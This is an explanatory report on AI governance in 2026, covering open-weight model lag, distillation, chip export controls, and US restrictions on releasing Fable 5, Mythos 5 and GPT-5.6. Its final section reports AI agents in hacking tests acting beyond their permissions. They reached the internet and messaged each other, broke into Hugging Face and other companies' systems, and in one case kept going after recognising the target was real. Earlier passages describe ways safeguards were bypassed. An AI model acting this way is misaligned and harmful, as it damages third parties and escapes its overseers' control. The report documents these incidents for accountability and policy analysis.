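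Falling costs alone do not explain how Chinese companies catch up in about six months. The computation needed falls 2.8-fold a year, or only about 40 percent in six months, so the $100 million run would still cost about $60 million. Epoch's data suggest that some companies have needed far less computation than that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much training computation, though it calls its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot had some other advantage, possibly distillation, better engineering or training aimed at benchmarks.

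Epoch's estimate also puts Kimi K2.5 below the European Union's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. A model nearly as capable as the best models of a few months earlier can therefore fall outside a rule meant to cover frontier models.

### Whether the leaders' advantage will shrink

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers' models will eventually perform almost as well as large developers' models, even if the large developers keep increasing their spending. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their formula is L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation, adjusted for better methods. More computation cannot bring the loss below 1.7, and each doubling of C removes only about a tenth of the loss above that level, so each further improvement takes more computation.

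They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model and benefits only from better methods and cheaper hardware, which multiply its effective computation by 3.92 each year. The leading developer has the same benefits but also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. With these numbers, the gap in loss between their models grows for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half of its peak. With an older version of the formula, in which computation reduces loss more slowly, the gap peaks after about ten years.

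This result assumes that both developers learn from the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer methods, such as learning by trial and error or from model-generated text, let the leader learn things that human text does not contain. These methods, used in later stages of training, have produced much of the recent progress, so the assumption is already doubtful. The formula also assumes that both developers get every improvement in method at the same time, which secrecy prevents.

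Even if the difference in loss shrinks, loss may not measure what matters. Gundlach and colleagues note that a small advantage can decide a contest, such as the one between attackers and defenders in hacking. Their evidence that models are becoming more alike is mixed. Among models in a fixed price range, the best scores on a test of academic knowledge moved closer to the best scores overall, but any test with a maximum score makes models look more alike as they approach it. A comparison of models by size was inconclusive.

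Estimates of the lag since then don't settle the question either. Epoch estimated a general lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell. But a criminal needs only a model good enough to break into a hospital's computers. As costs fall, more people can train such a model, whether or not the leaders pull further ahead. The leaders' advantage matters more for defence, because defenders with better models than attackers can find the flaws first.

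### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the US agencies' joint advisory (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) from models including Claude and GPT since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

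The advisory describes a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a provider blocked one route, they switched automatically to another. They also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which teaches a student model more than a final answer does.

Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model in 2024. The team had a second OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation is not illegal in itself and is common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict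 it in their terms of use. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

Informed sources disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Both sides have a stake in the answer because the US government wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

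The volume of copied text does not settle the dispute. A few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, but a small number of good examples can teach a model a great deal, as the distillation experiments with only 1,000 examples showed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises a possible explanation for Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits, which is that distillation passes on common skills better than rare ones. However, a shortage of chips for the later stages of training might cause the same weakness. The evidence supports the claim that distillation is an important shortcut, but not the claim that Chinese companies would be far behind without it.

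A provider can make distillation harder by checking customers, limiting requests and hiding a model's reasoning. It cannot stop distillation completely while it sells answers to the public, because distillers train their own models on those answers. Staged access helps while it lasts, since fewer accounts can query the model.

A model can be stolen even if it is not on sale. A thief with the weights gets the whole model, whereas distillation copies only some of its skills. Weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023, and so can methods. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A rule on model release would not have covered Ding or the files. Governments would have to address this problem through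 security requirements on developers or ordinary trade secret law.

### What safeguards and use rules lose after open release

UK AISI explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor requests, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. They can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often reverse that training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

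Open models often have few safeguards to remove. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and UK AISI and CAISI found the same of Kimi K3. Open models can also be cheap to run. UK AISI spent about $85 on one long attempt at a simulated network attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

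Rules on use still apply to people who run downloaded models, but police investigating an attack have only the traces it leaves behind, because they can't turn to a provider's account records and logs.

Attackers have started to use open models. Within days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither case shows that the attack would have failed without AI, but laws against hacking did not prevent either attack.

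Developers can still choose not to publish a model's weights. Axios reported that in August Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, though by October Epoch listed it as the top open-weight model for hacking. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The lag that American and European defenders face therefore depends partly on a few Chinese companies and their government, who could lengthen it at any time.

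### Chinese models in American companies

Most people who download Chinese models do so for ordinary reasons. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of an investigation begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) focuses on the use of open-weight Chinese models in American consumer products. The investigation found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that American developers offer no open alternative that competes on both price and performance.

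Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. These models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also launched products based on Chinese models, while others accuse Chinese companies of copying.

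The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

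The evidence that American companies use these models is strong, because it comes from the companies' own records. The evidence that they depend on them is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take six months, but that model was part of a larger system, and a company can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer goes out of business. Running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees accept. A hidden flaw in a model is a more serious concern, since ordinary tests might not find it.

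A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would work reasonably well against that danger, because contractors are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. It would not stop someone from using a Chinese model to attack a bank. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they would also give attackers another model to download.

### Controls on chips

The United States also restricts Chinese companies' access to chips. Its earlier export controls left a gap, because a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

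The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The added delay of roughly six months or more would be similar to the current lag. But the estimate comes from a company with a reason to complain, and it assumes the rule closes off all access.

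Chip controls also make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and use it repeatedly in training. Distillation does not remove the need for advanced chips, though, so the controls still constrain developers.

Chip controls restrict development by limiting who can train a powerful model, even though they leave American developers free to continue. A government that regulates only release and use at home, but depends on chip controls to keep its rivals months behind, is still restricting development in other countries. The new rule also has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

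### Hosting services and computing providers

The largest open models need several powerful server chips, so many users rent access from a hosting service. Governments can regulate that service even if they can't reach the developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty ways to govern inference (running a trained model to get answers) into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For example, a provider might keep records of its customers, prove which model it is running, or cut off a user who breaks the rules.

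The technology behind fifteen of the twenty mechanisms is already in commercial use. This overstates their readiness, because Ansari's rating does not require a mechanism to be good enough for regulators or hard to defeat. He finds that the mechanisms work only when the hosting service cooperates and the user has limited or moderate skill. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own servers. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, but controls on the surrounding platform, such as account bans, can survive.

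Ansari made the ratings himself, using evidence from four companies. A second person checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two as less ready. This reasonably supports the general picture, but not each individual rating.

Some researchers want companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, as banks must. Ansari notes that this is easier for training than for inference. A training customer is usually a large company that commits to a long job, whereas inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Reading those requests also intrudes on people's privacy much more than recording who rented a data centre for three months. A sensible rule might start with customers who use unusually large amounts of computing, since someone running hundreds of attacks at once would need that much.

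Regulating hosting services becomes less effective over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Once that happens, an attacker can run the model on their own hardware. Regulating hosts may therefore add several months to the open-weight lag, but it can't contain a capability permanently.

### Physical bottlenecks

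Some harmful plans need physical materials. For example, a person who wanted to make a dangerous virus with AI's help might have to order custom DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

AI can also help people evade such checks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar, and found that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can adapt, but every supplier has to install the update, because a buyer can go to one that hasn't. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short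 pieces of DNA in-house.

The difficulty of manufacturing sarin limited Aum Shinrikyo's use of it, and similar difficulties could limit some uses of AI. Hacking requires no manufacturing. An attacker needs only a model, a computer and a target, so the best place to intervene is usually the target.

### Preparing defenders

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a general case for this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and urge governments to reform the institutions that would provide it.

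In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued for resilience over non-proliferation, which is hard to enforce and can concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure would then affect everyone. Better defences help wherever the attacker's model came from. A bank that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer against attacks using stolen, distilled or downloaded models, and against skilled human attackers.

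Their emphasis on slow organisations also points to a weakness in the argument, since hospitals and water companies are slower to adapt than criminal gangs usually are. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot. A lag of four to seven months, which UK AISI describes as preparation time, helps only if defenders use it. Even DoorDash, a technology company with many engineers, expects to need about that long to replace one model.

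Defenders also need access to the better models during the lag. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* argues that the current lists of a few hundred approved organisations cannot be relied on to include the next target, and that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open models. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. Both can be partly right, because a defence that works once protects other organisations only after they install it.

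Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, which shows how much defenders can do with a head start. But a fix doesn't protect users until the update reaches their computers. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code, but had not yet sent to users, into working exploits for six versions of the browser. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once. Mozilla could reduce this risk by sending out updates sooner after it publishes a fix, though users would still have to install them.

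## US restrictions on releasing Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Mozilla could fix Firefox's flaws early because Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos Preview to the public. In June 2026 the US government began restricting releases too. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, but left both companies free to train successors to these models. The episode is therefore a fairly clean test of controlling release without controlling development.

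Anthropic had announced the limits on Mythos Preview on 7 April, under its Project Glasswing programme. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that the limits were necessary.

About 50 organisations had access at first. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, far more than the 200 or so included after the expansion.

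### The executive order of 2 June

At this point the government tested models only by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 with the Commerce Department's testing institute, now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Some officials wanted to go further and compared the system they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

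The order President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

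The order also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This clause prevents officials from using the order as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not remove powers that Congress had already given them, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

The order sets no penalty for staying out of the voluntary part, but a developer that does so may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner, according to Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden.

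### Two products from one model

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was only for the cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies that already had access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards that separated the two models. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. They intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 because defenders need the help that Fable 5 withholds.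 It kept records of traffic to both models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

The arrangement let Anthropic sell the model to everyone while limiting its hacking capabilities to a small group of selected users. It also meant that only the safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock a particular behaviour, from universal ones, which remove almost all the safeguards' effect. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass without finding one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal bypasses.

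On 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind. A week later it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough. A week is a short time for that judgment to change, even though the work had been going on for months.

### The order to Anthropic

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then reported bypassing one of Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to find software flaws. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

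On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The prohibition covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

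Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter had not explained the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of frontier models.

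Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, including several older Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The administration said that Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, since a company can be too slow to deal with a problem that turns out to be small. But the government did not publish the evidence that would show how serious the problem had looked on 12 June.

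Two weeks later, a second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls, so Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, while anybody could use Fable 5.

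The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to shut off the model for everyone while Anthropic improved them.

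### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason for the request was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

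On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. It had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. In practice, OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback on them, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

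OpenAI complied but objected publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyberdefenders and foreign partners. The company also reported that its strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own. This put it below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls critical. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

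| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Selected defenders | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | Anyone | Approved organisations | Approved companies |
| 9 July | Anyone | Selected organisations | Anyone |

After Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's coming release, a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

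The official's statement was probably legally correct about OpenAI, which had received a request, not an order. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, and refusing would have been a considerable risk. The statement was not true of Anthropic, because Lutnick had required the company to get a licence or face prosecution. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

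Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, argued that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from laws meant for other purposes. Roytburg and Nolan add that a company has nowhere to appeal if officials leave a customer off the list.

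### How access became an export

Export controls usually apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border. A customer in Paris could use Fable 5 while its weights stayed in the United States. To control such use, the Commerce Department treated remote access to the model as a transfer of controlled technology.

The restriction on foreigners inside the United States relied on the older rule on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if nobody leaves the country. If access to a model also counts as a transfer, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who types a question to Fable 5 causes an export to Canada.

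Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department often uses these private notices, known as "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers.

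Mayer Brown, a law firm, says using these powers on an AI model is novel. The department had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and the advice was still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner. The firm accepts that a risk from foreign intelligence services was plausible, given the models' reported hacking skills.

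The old advice is probably the most awkward of these points for the government, because companies had relied on it for more than a decade. A court might still have deferred to the department on national security.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised further objections in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the order. Their other questions were whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

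Acting without notice can be reasonable in an emergency. If someone had really given the public access to Mythos 5's hacking skills, several weeks of consultation would have been too slow. But an emergency power needs rules about evidence and about when the restriction ends, and in this case even members of Congress had to ask what those rules were.

Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) connects this suspicion with the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply chain risk in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken the suspicion, because they show that officials worried about similar abilities in another company's model. They don't remove it, because OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already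 using.

Legion LegalTech, one of those customers, sued the government on 23 June. The San Jose start-up makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted and asked a judge to cancel it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. The government can therefore still argue that access to the next model is an export.

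Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It complied with the order and did not join its customer's lawsuit.

### What the restrictions achieved

The shutdown shows how much control a government can have over a hosted model. Officials sent one letter on a Friday afternoon, and within hours Anthropic had cut off users worldwide. Nobody can cut off access this way once users have downloaded a model's weights. The speed also depended on Anthropic being within reach of American law and willing to comply immediately.

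The order was fast but imprecise. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but the order also shut out Americans because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that checking people at login would not have been enough because companies build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use one through a sales tool or a programming environment without knowing it. If governments want to restrict only some users, developers and their customers need to set up identity checks before an emergency.

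Anthropic still had the weights and could keep training new models. Lutnick's first letter kept the company's foreign employees from using the models for two weeks, but the published accounts mention no limit on what its American staff could do with them.

It is hard to identify harm that the pause prevented. The government has not identified a specific attack, though a prevented attack might leave no evidence. Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported bypass gave users nothing they could not get from other models, including one from China. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product, but other researchers could repeat the tests. The clearest benefits are the better classifier and Anthropic's promises of cooperation, and the government might have obtained both by asking. In OpenAI's case, the delay gave testers about two more weeks with the model, but nobody has published what the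 testers found in that time.

Some of the harm from the restrictions fell on defenders. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access to it for two weeks. More than 120 security experts and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Legion said that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot, although it had used the model for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. No one has published an estimate of the total cost.

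The delays were also short. Fable 5 returned to the public after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had its general release 13 days after its preview. By comparison, British testers estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* notes that the ban ended just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

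The episode also shows that testing before release can miss serious problems. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but the bypass that alarmed officials came from Amazon after the launch. Government tests can still find serious problems, but officials also need a way to act on later discoveries, and the executive order of 2 June mostly covered the period before release.

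### The unpublished framework and later releases

The administration replaced these improvised measures with a voluntary framework, which it finished by its deadline at the start of August and reviewed with the industry on 4 August. It has not published the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

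The framework is weakest for open models, whose release is the hardest to undo and for which a review before publication would be the last chance to act. The framework may also affect competition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people expect open developers to gain from having fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

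During the review of up to 30 days, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which the June measures mostly did not restrict. But the restriction would come late, because officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and a company's engineers may have been using a model for months by then.

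Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

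The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since they could show an enemy what to look for. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of a review or how a company can challenge a decision. Developers need this information to plan a release, and the public needs it to judge whether officials treat competitors equally.

Anthropic still offers paired products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version of Mythos, which is available only to cyberdefenders and life scientists the company has vetted. Claude Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Security teams and biologists can now apply for access through standing verification programmes, so access depends less on an invitation than it did in April. Anthropic presents these limits as its own policy, but outsiders cannot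 tell how far the government shaped them because the framework is secret and participation is voluntary.

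## Harm during testing and internal use

In June 2026, while the US government was deciding who could use Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, it placed few limits on how Anthropic and OpenAI used models internally. That month, an unreleased OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) broke into an Australian government website. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered three companies' systems.

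No customer was using the models in any of these cases. A rule that begins at release could not have prevented them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI used a difficult test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In the test, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other, but they did both and looked for solutions in other people's systems.

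Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. It went on general release that same week, on 9 July, but the copies in the test ran without all the safeguards customers' copies had.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

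The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found those answers. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, but the managers who responded did not know about the messages. They repaired the software and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded months earlier.

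Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

OpenAI was already using a system elsewhere that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests, which were among its most dangerous experiments. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in August, after studying the incident closely, so the version available in July might have done worse.

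### Anthropic's security tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, and four of those runs affected the same company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps run the tests, had left them with internet access.

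The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The first two are products, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the tests as pre-deployment. All three ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, though their safety training was still in place.

Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and the model took credentials from that company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued.

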